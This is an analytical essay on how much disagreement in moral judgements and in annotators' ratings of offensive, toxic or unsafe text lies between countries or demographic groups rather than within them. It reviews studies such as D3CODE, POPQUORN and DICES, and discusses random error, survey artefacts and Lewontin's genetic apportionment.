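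One yes-or-no verdict per person isn't enough to separate a group's average from the spread among its members. Suppose 70% of people in a country approve of a sacrifice. That could mean that 70% would always approve and 30% never would, or that everyone weighs the considerations the same way and has a 70% chance of approving on any occasion. The variance in verdicts is 0.21 either way. If people judged a second, equivalent dilemma, everyone would give the same answer twice in the first case, but only 58% would in the second. Real people probably fall somewhere in between, since verdicts can shift with the circumstances. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) found this among Japanese students.

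Even 13 verdicts are few for estimating so many weights. When a person's answers give little information about a weight, the model relies on the group average, which makes individuals look more alike than they are. The variance of the group distribution is a better measure of the real spread. But the model uses a bell curve for that distribution, so a country with two opposed camps would look like one group with a wide spread.

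Researchers still use these data in ways that hide differences between individuals. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) follows Kim and colleagues in using moral weights, but fits one set of weights to each country and treats each of the 137 countries as a single voter, which removes all variation within countries. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps individuals separate but includes only those who gave between 100 and 500 responses. That is equivalent to nearly eight sessions or more, so these people are unlikely to be typical even of the website's visitors.

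### Who took part, and in what kind of dilemma

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and they don't represent their countries. About 70% of those who answered its survey were men. Of the roughly 20,000 people in the trolley study who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education. They were also fairly secular and left-leaning. As with student samples, these imbalances could raise or lower the between-country share. The shortage of religious people probably hides some disagreement, because countries differ so much in religiousness.

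Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers in the Moral Machine to match the population's age, gender, income and education, and the strongest preferences barely changed. But they did this only for the United States, and the correction assumes that, for example, older women who visit the website think like older women who don't.

Internet samples also leave out some of the people who might differ most. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less willing than Canadians to put the greater good above moral rules.

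The dilemmas are artificial. Moral Machine visitors know for certain who will die, and the characters are all strangers. Pflanzer et al. (2025) point out that real driving decisions often arise in mundane situations. Results for invented crashes may therefore be a poor guide to how much people disagree over ordinary risks on the road.

Visitors also have to choose which group to save, even if they think a car should treat everyone equally. The psychologists Bigman and Gray challenged the Moral Machine's results on these grounds, according to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* In reply, the Moral Machine team released data from sliders that let visitors rate how much each factor mattered to them. These data also suggested that visitors preferred unequal treatment. But the sliders' starting positions reflected each visitor's earlier choices and may have influenced the answers.

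## How much do annotators' group labels explain of their ratings?

Group labels typically explain between 1% and 10% of the variation in how people rate texts for offensiveness, toxicity or safety. Differences between texts and between annotators who share a label explain much more. Many of the same studies also report highly statistically significant differences between groups. Both results can be right, because studies can detect a small difference with confidence, and groups may disagree sharply over only a few texts.

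### Offensiveness ratings from 21 countries

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compares average ratings across the eight cultural regions in the D3CODE dataset. For the dataset, 4,309 people in 21 countries each rated about 35 English social media comments on a five-point scale, from not offensive at all (0) to extremely offensive (4).

Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The exceptions were Western Europe and North America; sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian cultural sphere; and Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). The differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status. Giving half of the annotators a definition of extremely offensive language made the regions somewhat more alike, but significant differences remained.

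These differences are modest. Across the eight regions, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in the Sinosphere and Oceania to 1.19 in the Arab region. The standard deviation was 1.22 within the Sinosphere and 1.48 within the Arab region. If we counted those two regions equally and ignored the other six, only about 2% of the variance in ratings would lie between them.

Davani and colleagues also used a multilevel model to divide the variance. The last column of the table includes only what depends on an annotator's general strictness.

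| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of the variance due to who is rating |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals in the same country | 39.5% | 91.6% |
| Countries in the same region | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Regions | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Everything else, such as differences between comments and random error | 56.9% | – |

Country and region together account for 3.6% of all the variance in ratings, or about 8% of the 43.1% that comes from differences between raters. The 8% figure is the better measure of how much people's general sensitivity to offensive language varies by country and region. More than nine tenths of the variation in sensitivity is therefore among people in the same country. *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* reports a similar pattern in 18,125 toxicity ratings by crowd workers from 50 countries.

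The D3CODE sample may understate the differences between countries, because the researchers accepted only people who described themselves as highly proficient in English. Proficient English speakers in Egypt and Vietnam may have more in common with each other than Egyptians and Vietnamese do in general. The Chinese sample may instead exaggerate the differences. Its average rating was below 0.6, but more than two thirds of its annotators were between 30 and 50 years old, an unusually high proportion, so the low ratings may partly reflect the annotators' ages.

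### What Care and Purity scores add

Davani and colleagues treat a rating of offensiveness as a moral judgement, so they also measured annotators' moral concerns. After rating the comments, annotators filled in a 36-statement version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores each person from 1 to 5 on six concerns. Two of the six are Care, which is about protecting others from emotional and physical harm, and Purity, which is about avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation.

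These two concerns accounted for part of the regional differences. Regions differ in their average Care and Purity scores, and people with higher scores tend to give higher ratings. The indirect effects through these scores were small, at 0.034 points for Care and 0.007 for Purity. The other four concerns, which include loyalty and authority, had no significant indirect effect.

The researchers then split each person's score into their country's average and their own deviation from it. Annotators who scored one point above their country's average on Care gave ratings 0.14 points higher on average. For Purity, the difference was 0.05 points. The country averages had no significant effect, which Davani and colleagues interpret as a sign that individual concerns matter more than national ones.

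The estimates don't support that interpretation. For Care, the estimated effect of the country average was 0.27, almost twice the individual effect, and for Purity both effects were 0.05. The country effects weren't statistically significant because 21 countries are too few to estimate them precisely.

Care scores also explain little about individuals. Even if they had a standard deviation of a full point among people in the same country, which would be very wide for a five-point scale, an effect of 0.14 points would account for only about 1% of the variance in ratings. Most of the 39.5% must come from other sources, such as experiences the questionnaire doesn't cover or personal habits in using the rating scale.

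### Ten datasets and a presidential vote

Labels that each explain little might explain more together. Hu and Collier tested this in ten datasets of rated texts. They use "persona variable" for anything known about an annotator, including demographic labels, attitudes and behaviours such as media use. The table shows how much of the variance in ratings these variables explain together. The last column, calculated from their results, excludes the variance between texts.

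| Judgement and annotators | Persona variables | Share of all variance | Share of variance within a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media posts, US | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| Social acceptability of actions, mostly US | Demographics | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Irony, five countries | Demographics | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Toxicity of tweets, US | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 10.4% |
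| Sentiment of tweets, US | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Social bias, US and Canada | Demographics | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN), US | Demographics | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets, volunteers in 87 countries | Demographics | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN), US | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social acceptability of actions, volunteers in 87 countries | Demographics | 0.5% | 1.0% |
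| Vote for US president, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | – |

For rated texts, persona variables explain between 0.5% and 10.6% of all variance, and between 1% and 15% of people's disagreement about the same text. Hu and Collier's summary gives 1.4% as the lowest figure, although their table includes the 0.5%. A share from one dataset is a poor guide to another, even when the question is the same. In both datasets on social acceptability, people judged actions described on Reddit, and demographics explained 9.7% of the variance in one and 0.5% in the other.

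The 71.9% for the presidential vote comes from 2,728 Americans in a national election survey. Hu and Collier attribute this high share to political polarisation, which makes votes easier to predict, while a tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation. That may be part of the reason, but the predictors of the vote include attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Some political attitudes are nearly the same thing as an intention to vote for a particular candidate, just as party membership partly consists of views on abortion. The vote is also a single question, so differences between texts add nothing to the total variance.

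The highest figure for rated texts, 10.6%, comes from the only one of the ten datasets that includes all three kinds of variable. Two others include attitudes, and these results don't show how much of the variance demographics alone would explain in any of the three. The other seven figures are for demographics only and range from 0.5% to 9.7%.

### Giving each annotator a separate baseline

*Who and What?* gave each annotator a random intercept (a personal baseline), the person term of the crossed model. The study covered more than 205,000 ratings in four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language. It tested up to 19 annotator characteristics, hundreds of text features, and combinations of the two.

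With so many possible effects, some would look important by chance, so the researchers used a statistical method that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. Under the model, the true value has a 90% probability of lying within this interval.

No annotator characteristic survived by itself in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, just as none did in POPQUORN. Some did survive in combination with features of the text:

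- In POPQUORN, besides the interaction between age and hateful words, the effect of people's names in a comment differed by gender.
- In the hate speech corpus, the effect of words that express surprise depended on the annotator's ideology, and the effect of hedges such as "probably" depended on education.
- Hindu annotators in the same corpus gave lower ratings to texts with many misspellings and non-standard words. This looks like an accident of sampling, because more Hindu annotators happened to receive such texts.

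For D3CODE, the researchers split the annotators into two random halves and analysed each half separately. Care was the only characteristic that, by itself, had an effect that passed a strict test in both halves. About half of all the effects that passed did so in both halves. Others passed in only one, such as Egyptian annotators' distinctive reaction to abusive words. Even effects that pass a strict test may therefore not hold for another sample from the same population.

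The fourth dataset contains toxicity ratings of social media posts. Two characteristics survived in all three subsets the researchers analysed: whether the annotator considered the comment fine to see and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are opinions about the comment being rated, so they are little help in identifying what kind of person finds comments toxic.

### Why earlier studies found larger group effects

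An earlier analysis of POPQUORN found significant effects of race, age and other labels. *Who and What?* repeated that analysis with and without annotator intercepts to see why. In both versions, annotators aged 25 to 29 rated comments 0.30 points lower than the comparison age group. Adding the intercepts raised the standard error from 0.04 to 0.16, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance from less than one in a billion to about 6%. The other label effects hardly changed in size either, but none remained significant.

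POPQUORN has 13,036 ratings but only 262 annotators, who each rated about 50 comments, and a model without intercepts treats every rating as independent evidence. The true standard error for a label is larger by roughly this factor:

**√(1 + (m − 1) × r)**

Here *m* is the number of ratings per annotator and *r* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, after allowing for differences between comments. The standard errors in POPQUORN grew by a factor of about 3.6, which implies an *r* of 0.24. With that correlation, the 13,036 ratings contain about as much information about age groups as 1,000 ratings by 1,000 different people.

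The new analysis shows that 262 people are too few to settle whether age affects ratings, however many comments each person rates. With a standard error of 0.16, a study would miss a real difference of 0.3 points about half the time.

A small number of annotators can also inflate the share of variance that labels explain. The repeated POPQUORN analysis used 16 predictors for gender, race, age and education. With 262 annotators, 16 meaningless predictors would on average explain 16/261, or about 6%, of the variance between annotators' baselines. Those baselines account for about 24% of the variance within a text, so chance alone would contribute about 1.5 percentage points. If Hu and Collier used a similar set of labels, more than a third of their 4.1% for POPQUORN could be due to chance. They found that adding an annotator term hardly changed their estimates, but it also hardly changed the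 estimates in the repeated POPQUORN analysis, which were still very uncertain.

The same problem affects *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a newer study that asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to AI models from 0 to 100. Annotators with more experience of toxicity online gave higher ratings, as did frequent users of social media. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion were not significant predictors by themselves.

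Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in these ratings. Adding combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues argue that the trait share is low partly because of the study's design, since most of the variation is between requests.

Even 6.9% may be too high. The models of annotators' traits had a baseline for each request but none for each annotator, and the larger model kept 24 predictors. In a sample of 100 people, 24 meaningless predictors would explain about 24% of the differences between the people's baselines. If those differences made up a fifth of the total variance, the predictors could explain nearly 5% of the total by chance alone.

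### Do members of a group agree with each other?

A group can have an unusual average even if its members don't agree with each other. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a way to measure agreement directly. They calculate how much the members of a group agree among themselves and how much they agree with everyone else. Both calculations use the same basic formula:

**agreement = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance**

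An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The group association index is agreement within the group divided by agreement with outsiders. An index above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the opposite.

To test whether an index could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators and recalculate the index each time. They keep each annotator's ratings together, so multiple ratings from one person don't count as independent evidence about a group.

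Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each of the 104 annotators living in the United States rated the safety of every conversation. Age and gender made no significant difference by themselves. The table shows groups defined by race or ethnicity, alone or with gender, whose index differed significantly from chance.

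| Group | Annotators | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine (Latin American) women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine annotators | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with each other largely because they preferred the answer "safe" by nearly three to one. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with each other, so knowing that an annotator was an Asian woman would do little to help predict her ratings. But each of these groups had only nine people, and of the indices in the table, only the one for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of groups tested.

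The index also makes group differences look larger than they are, because it divides one small number by another. Disagreement was 78% of the level expected by chance among White men, and 83% between White men and other annotators. An index of 1.26 therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 5 percentage points.

In D3CODE, the index was significantly above 1 for six of the eight regions. The highest was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, where people disagreed with each other about 4% less than with people from other regions. Annotators in the Sinosphere gave some of the lowest average offensiveness ratings, but their index was 1.00, so they agreed with each other no more than with people from other regions about which comments were offensive.

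### Why significant differences can have small shares

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) modelled safety ratings from eight datasets, giving each annotator and each item its own baseline. Adding demographic labels to the model reduced the variance between annotators' baselines by 5.25% on average. Adding cultural zone, which groups countries with similar values and histories, reduced it by 5.08%. Each kind of label improved the model significantly in six of the eight datasets.

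The size of the reduction had little to do with its statistical significance. In D3CODE, age and gender reduced the variance between annotators' baselines by only 0.8%, but with more than 4,000 annotators the result was highly significant. In another dataset, with about 500 annotators, demographic labels reduced the variance by 10.5%, but the result was not significant.

The 25 significant differences between pairs of regions in D3CODE have the same explanation. With about 540 people in each region, a gap of roughly 0.1 points on the five-point scale is enough to be statistically significant. With a gap that small, only about 0.1% of the variance lies between the two regions.

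The choice of texts also matters, because researchers often select ones they expect people to disagree about. Half of the 4,554 comments in Davani and colleagues' D3CODE come from a pool with toxicity scores mostly near the middle of the scale, where earlier annotators had disagreed most. Another 40% mention a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% express moral sentiments. In *PluriHarms*, 64% of the requests come from the middle of the intended range of harm.

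A text that everyone considers harmless can't reveal differences between groups, so disputed texts make those differences easier to detect than a random selection would. But people in the same group also disagree more about disputed texts, so the between-group share rises only if the texts concern something that divides the groups. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, for example, ideology divided annotators far more over the label "speculation" than over conspiracy content.

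Group labels can also explain only a small share of the overall variation in ratings when the difference between groups depends on the item (a group-by-item interaction). One comment in D3CODE criticised the Roman Catholic Church for taking decades to "wise up". Saakyan and colleagues compared its ratings from two sets of countries that both place a high value on self-expression, one more secular and the other more traditional. None of the eight annotators from the more secular countries considered the comment harmful, but all five from the more traditional countries did.

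To find out how common such texts are, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants by whether they are secular or traditional and whether they emphasise self-expression or survival. They call a text culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of the texts fit this definition. Under a stricter threshold, the figure was about 3%.

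Some of these texts probably qualify by chance, because the method accepts as few as three annotators from a quadrant. If 35% of people in every quadrant considered a text unsafe, at least two of three annotators from a given quadrant would call it unsafe 28% of the time, which could make that quadrant look different from the others.

Group labels can explain little of the overall disagreement even if a tenth of the texts divide groups. Suppose a label explains 40% of the disagreement about a tenth of the texts and 2% of the disagreement about the rest, and people disagree equally about all of them. The label then explains about 6% of the disagreement across the whole dataset. This is close to the highest share that Wang and colleagues found for any single label within texts in three datasets, which was 6.2%.

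## How far do random error and survey artefacts change the figures?

Random error makes published between-group shares too low, probably by about a third for single moral questions. Other errors can raise or lower the shares. Even with these errors taken into account, country is unlikely to be the main source of disagreement about general values, but it may account for close to half of people's stable disagreement about sexuality.

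### Why random error lowers the share

A person's answer to a moral question depends partly on passing influences, such as mood or a misread word. The resulting errors mostly cancel out in a large group's average, but they spread out the individual answers, so they count as within-group variation.

Suppose people's stable opinions have a variance of 100, of which 20 lies between groups, so the true between-group share is 20%. If random error adds another 100, the total variance is 200 and the observed share is 10%. Reliability is the fraction of the total variance that is stable, here 100/200, or 0.5.

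**observed share = true share × reliability**

This formula assumes that the error is independent of the group. If everyone in one country misreads a question in the same way, the country's average changes too.

Dividing the observed share by the reliability gives the true share, but only if the reliability comes from a sample with the same mix of groups. Most studies measure reliability within a single country. With *r* for reliability within a group, the correction is

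**true share = observed share / (observed share + r × (1 − observed share))**

Scales built from several questions give larger between-group shares because averaging *k* answers divides the variance of the random error by *k*. In the example, averaging the answers to four questions about the same opinion would reduce the error variance from 100 to 25 and raise the observed share from 10% to 16%.

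Averaging also removes real differences of opinion on particular questions. In the earlier example, country accounted for 8% of the variance in answers to each of ten questions and 19% of the variance in their average. About 64% of the variance in each answer was specific to that question. If half of this was random error, removing only the error would raise country's share for a single question to 12%. The rest of the increase to 19% comes from averaging away real disagreement, such as that between people who accept both divorce and abortion and people who accept only divorce.

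### How often people repeat their moral judgements

The usual way to measure reliability is to ask people the same question twice and correlate their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this with six sacrificial dilemmas in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). They asked 288 people, nearly all British, to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 and averaged 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale.

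Most of these changes don't look like considered changes of mind. When 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed a rating before were more likely to change it again. Only about a sixth of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them.

Responses to general moral statements are not clearly more reliable than responses to dilemmas. For the five scales of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 from one study and 0.46 to 0.75 from another. Each scale combines several statements, so responses to single statements are probably less reliable. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found similar stability for dilemmas and for the statements in two moral questionnaires.

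People also change their answers when choosing between two options. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain. In the larger of two studies, 52 participants judged the same six pairs up to 20 times over two weeks. On the three pairs that divided opinion, participants departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time.

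These percentages imply a reliability of roughly 0.55 to 0.6. On the most evenly divided pair, the variance was 0.25 across all choices and averaged about 0.10 within each person's repeated choices, so about 60% of the variation was stable.

People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They were also less consistent when their own priorities made the two patients nearly equal.

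On the three uncontroversial pairs, people repeated their usual choice at least 99% of the time, yet reliability was close to zero. Almost everyone held the same view, so the few dissenting choices were mostly slips. Questions about bribery may have a similar problem, because when nearly everyone agrees, a small amount of error can make up much of the variation.

### Annotators who rate the same text twice

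Ratings of disputed texts may be much less reliable. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, asked 16 crowd workers in the United States to label 50 texts as offensive or not, and to relabel them two weeks later. On average, a worker gave the same label both times in 74.4% of cases, while two different workers agreed in 68.3%.

Workers therefore disagreed with themselves 25.6% of the time and with each other 31.7% of the time. For yes-or-no answers, the chance of disagreement is proportional to the variance, so about 81% of the disagreement between workers could be random error, and the other 19% would reflect stable differences between people. These figures are rough because the sample was small, and the researchers chose texts because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

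Few researchers check for such error. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

Giving each annotator a personal baseline avoids much of the random error, because the baseline draws on many ratings. The 8% share for country and region in D3CODE comes from such baselines, so it needs little further correction. But it covers only how strict people are in general, and their reactions to particular texts are probably measured less reliably.

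### Correcting a published share

In Saucier and colleagues' student samples, country accounted for an average of 12% of the variance in answers to questions about moral foundations. With the average retest correlation of 0.66 from the dilemma study, the corrected share is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.66 × 0.88), or 17%. This calculation makes four assumptions:

- Random error doesn't shift any country's average.
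- Students in the surveyed countries answer as consistently as the mostly British participants in the dilemma study.
- Single statements about moral foundations are as reliable as ratings of dilemmas.
- Any change of answer within a week is error.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded people who failed an attention check, including 68 of the 356 who returned for the second round. Samples with less careful respondents would have lower reliability, so the true country share would be higher. The table shows the corrected country share at three levels of reliability within countries.

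| Subject and published share | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.66 | Reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten values, 8% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Moral foundations, 12% | 15% | 17% | 21% |
| Sexuality, 31% | 36% | 41% | 47% |

Country would account for half of the stable disagreement about moral foundations only if reliability within countries were as low as 0.14. For disagreement about sexuality, a reliability of 0.45 would be low enough.

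### Translation and differences in meaning

Errors that affect a whole country change its average answer, so asking more people doesn't remove them. Their effect depends on whether they are related to the real differences between countries:

**observed variance between groups = true variance + variance of the errors + 2 × covariance of the two**

There is no obvious reason why translation mistakes would follow real moral differences between countries, so the covariance between the two should be near zero and the mistakes should raise the between-country share of the variance. Suppose the true variance is 10 between countries and 100 within them, which gives a share of 9%. If translation mistakes add 3 to the variance between countries, the share rises to 11.5%. Researchers usually check for these mistakes by back-translation, in which a second translator puts the questions back into the original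 language so that they can compare the two versions.

Even a correct translation can mean something different to people in another country. To look for such differences, researchers test for measurement invariance, which means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in every group. There are three main levels:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together in every group.
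- **Metric invariance:** each question is equally closely related to the underlying attitude in every group.
- **Scalar invariance:** people with the same underlying attitude give the same answer on average, whatever group they belong to.

Scalar invariance is needed both to compare averages and to interpret the country share as a difference in attitudes. Without it, a question may seem harsher or milder in some countries, which usually raises the share. Without metric invariance, a question may measure the attitude poorly in some countries, which adds unrelated variation within them and can lower the share.

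Moral questionnaires often pass these tests only in part. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found support for five distinct moral concerns in 30 societies, but the questions' links to those concerns differed between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and others. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* tested questions about whether good and evil are real forces. Strict tests gave only marginal support for partial metric invariance, while a more lenient method supported partial scalar invariance.

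These tests show whether averages are comparable, but they don't directly show how many percentage points of a country share are false. Saucier and colleagues' question about whether being good at math bears on right and wrong had an 18% country share. This suggests the false part can be large, though that question is probably an extreme case. The tests also need several questions about the same attitude, so they can't check a single question about abortion.

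### Habits of agreeing and choosing extremes

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Mayer and Siegenthaler (2017) describe this habit as stronger in cultures high in collectivism and power distance. If every statement expresses a traditional view, people in those cultures will seem more traditional than they are. This raises the country share if they really are more traditional than others, and lowers it if they are less so. Researchers can measure the habit by averaging each person's answers to many unrelated statements, including some with opposite meanings.

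People also differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* compared how 5,162 high school students answered 57 questions on seven-point scales. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than those in Canada and the United States, and the Americans chose the extremes most often.

A tendency to choose extreme answers creates a false difference between countries only when opinion leans to one side. Suppose people in two countries hold the same views, but those in one country give answers 50% further from the midpoint. If opinion is evenly balanced around the midpoint, both countries have the same average. If instead the country with less extreme answers averages one point above the midpoint, with a standard deviation of one point, the between-country share is about 4%.

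Standardising each person's answers can remove much of the effect of both habits. In Saucier and colleagues' data, it lowered the average country share by about 2 percentage points and the share for religious practice by 8. Standardising can also remove real differences, because someone may agree with many statements out of conviction. Response habits therefore probably add only a few percentage points to most country shares.

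### Comparing oneself with one's compatriots

People often judge themselves against those around them. A man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall may feel tall in a country where men average 5 feet 8, while a man who is 5 feet 11 may feel short where they average 6 feet. Similarly, people in a very traditional country may call themselves only moderately traditional. This reference-group effect lowers the country share by bringing national averages closer together.

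In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues tested it with 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Participants answered three versions of the same questions about independence and interdependence (seeing oneself as closely connected to others). The table shows how much of the variance in the difference between a person's independence and interdependence scores lay between the two groups.

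| Comparison in the question | Share between nationalities | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | Canadians relatively more independent |
| People from the other country | 31% | Canadians relatively more independent |
| People from one's own country | 8% | Japanese relatively more independent |

The wording clearly affects the result, but the 31% isn't a corrected version of the 3%, because asking Canadians to compare themselves with Japanese people may lead them to answer from a stereotype. Heine and colleagues therefore also compared European and Asian Canadians, who probably judge themselves against similar people. Ethnic background accounted for 4% of the variance in the same measure, while the difference between the Canadian and Japanese samples was not significant.

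Personality research provides similar evidence. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* compared national measures of conscientiousness with behavioural and demographic data that should predict it. These predictors correlated strongly with perceptions of national character but not with self-reports. The typical country share of 3.3% for personality may therefore be too low, which would make it a less useful benchmark for the share for values.

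Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, dispute that the reference group effect distorts cross-cultural comparisons. They used two international surveys in which people rated their own social and economic status. People in richer countries rated themselves considerably higher, whereas the ratings should be unrelated to national wealth if people compared themselves only with their compatriots.

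This result rules out an effect strong enough to erase national differences in status, but not a weaker one. If every national average moved halfway towards the world average, the correlation with wealth would stay the same, but the variance between countries would fall by three quarters. Status also has visible signs, such as housing and income, that traditional values lack.

One way to detect different standards is to ask people in every country to rate the same fictional characters as well as themselves. If people in two countries rate the same character differently, their standards probably differ. *The effect of response style on self-reported conscientiousness across 20 countries* (2012) used this method, known as anchoring vignettes.

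The reference-group effect is probably weaker for moral judgements than for self-descriptions. People often have to compare themselves with others to say how traditional they are, but not to say whether abortion is justifiable.

### Who answers and which countries take part

Using student samples can raise or lower the share of variance that lies between countries. Suppose the variance in the general population is 12 between countries and 88 within them. If the variance within countries is a fifth lower among students, the share rises from 12% to 15%. If the variance between countries is also two fifths lower, the share falls to 9%. Testing this requires asking students and representative samples in the same countries the same questions.

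Recruiting online can affect both random error and the range of opinions. Abercrombie and colleagues accepted only workers with a perfect approval record on the recruitment site. Of the 30 who started, 16 completed both rounds of every task. People who complete such a study may answer more consistently than ordinary survey respondents. If so, the retest figures overstate the reliability of ordinary surveys.

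Requiring fluent English probably lowers the country share, because fluent speakers are more likely to have lived abroad. Heine and colleagues found that Japanese students who had spent an average of 13 months in a Western country described themselves as more independent than other Japanese students did. The difference accounted for 3% of the variance in independence. Living abroad may have changed them, or more independent people may choose to go. Either way, a sample with many such students would make Japan look more like Canada.

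The choice of countries can matter more than any of these features of the participants. Dropping Sweden and Indonesia from Pew's data, for example, would lower the country share for abortion from 26% to about 21%. Researchers can check how much their results depend on a few countries by leaving out one country at a time and recalculating the share, but this can't show how much adding unsurveyed countries would change it.

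### Which errors could change the overall picture

For general values and moral foundations, most stable disagreement would lie within countries even if two large errors were combined. Suppose reliability within countries is 0.66, and respondents' comparisons of themselves with compatriots have moved every national average halfway towards the world average. The true share between countries would then be 35% for Schwartz's values, compared with the published 8%, and 45% for moral foundations, compared with the published 12%.

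The conclusion is less secure for sexuality. Allowing for random error alone, the true country share could be 41%. If respondents' comparisons of themselves with their compatriots had also moved national averages a quarter of the way towards the world average, the share would be 55%. A shift that large seems unlikely for questions about whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. But it is quite possible that country accounts for nearly half of people's stable disagreement about sexuality.

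Random error matters much less for ethnic groups within a country. Correcting for a reliability of 0.66 would raise the average between-group share from 1.2% to only about 1.8%. But random error may account for most of the apparent disagreement in single ratings of disputed texts, so one rating is weak evidence of an annotator's own view or a group's.

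## Can groups differ clearly when their labels say little about each member?

Groups can differ clearly on average even when a group label is a poor guide to any one member's answer. Geneticists argued over this for decades, and much of their reasoning also applies to moral disagreement.

Suppose 5% of the variance in answers to a moral question lies between two groups of equal size, a little less than the share between countries for general values. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the two averages are 0.46 within-group standard deviations apart, and the curves overlap by about 82%. The best guess of a person's group from one answer is the group with the nearer average, and this guess is right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

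### The argument over human genes

The best-known between-group shares in genetics come from Richard Lewontin's *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (1972). Lewontin examined 17 genes in populations that he sorted into seven races. For each gene, he calculated the average diversity within single populations, then the diversity of each race as a whole, then that of the species. Each increase from one level to the next is diversity between groups. On average, 85.4% of the diversity lay within populations, 8.3% between populations of the same race, and 6.3% between races. The share within populations ranged from 63.6% for the Duffy blood group to 99.7% for a protein called Xm.

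These percentages aren't exactly comparable with the fixation index (FST), because Lewontin used a measure of diversity from information theory. If 30% of one population and 70% of another carry a genetic variant, 16% of the variance lies between them, but Lewontin's measure gives 12%. He also gave small, isolated populations the same weight as large ones, which he said exaggerated the differences between groups.

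Winther (2022) repeated Lewontin's calculations in *Lewontin 1972 The Apportionment of Human Diversity Apportionment Check and Recalculation* and found errors for every gene. The corrected split is 86%, 7% and 7%, so the main result hardly changes. Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg, in *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity*, call the 85% figure indispensable to accounts of human genetic variation.

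Lewontin concluded that racial classification had virtually no genetic significance. Since he also considered it socially destructive, he saw no justification for continuing it.

Edwards (2003), in *Human genetic diversity*, accepted Lewontin's percentages but rejected his conclusion about classification. He considered two populations of equal size and a genetic variant carried by 30% of one and 70% of the other. In this case, 84% of the variance lies within populations, close to Lewontin's figure, and guessing a person's population from this gene alone is wrong 30% of the time.

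Edwards then supposed that 100 such genes vary independently of one another within each population. Members of one population carry 30 of the variants on average, and members of the other carry 70. The standard deviation within each population is only 4.6, so counting a person's variants almost always identifies their population. Even with 20 genes, the error rate is only about 3%. For each gene, 84% of the variance is still within populations, but 95% of the variance in the count is between them. This is because the differences between populations add up across genes, while much of the individual variation cancels out.

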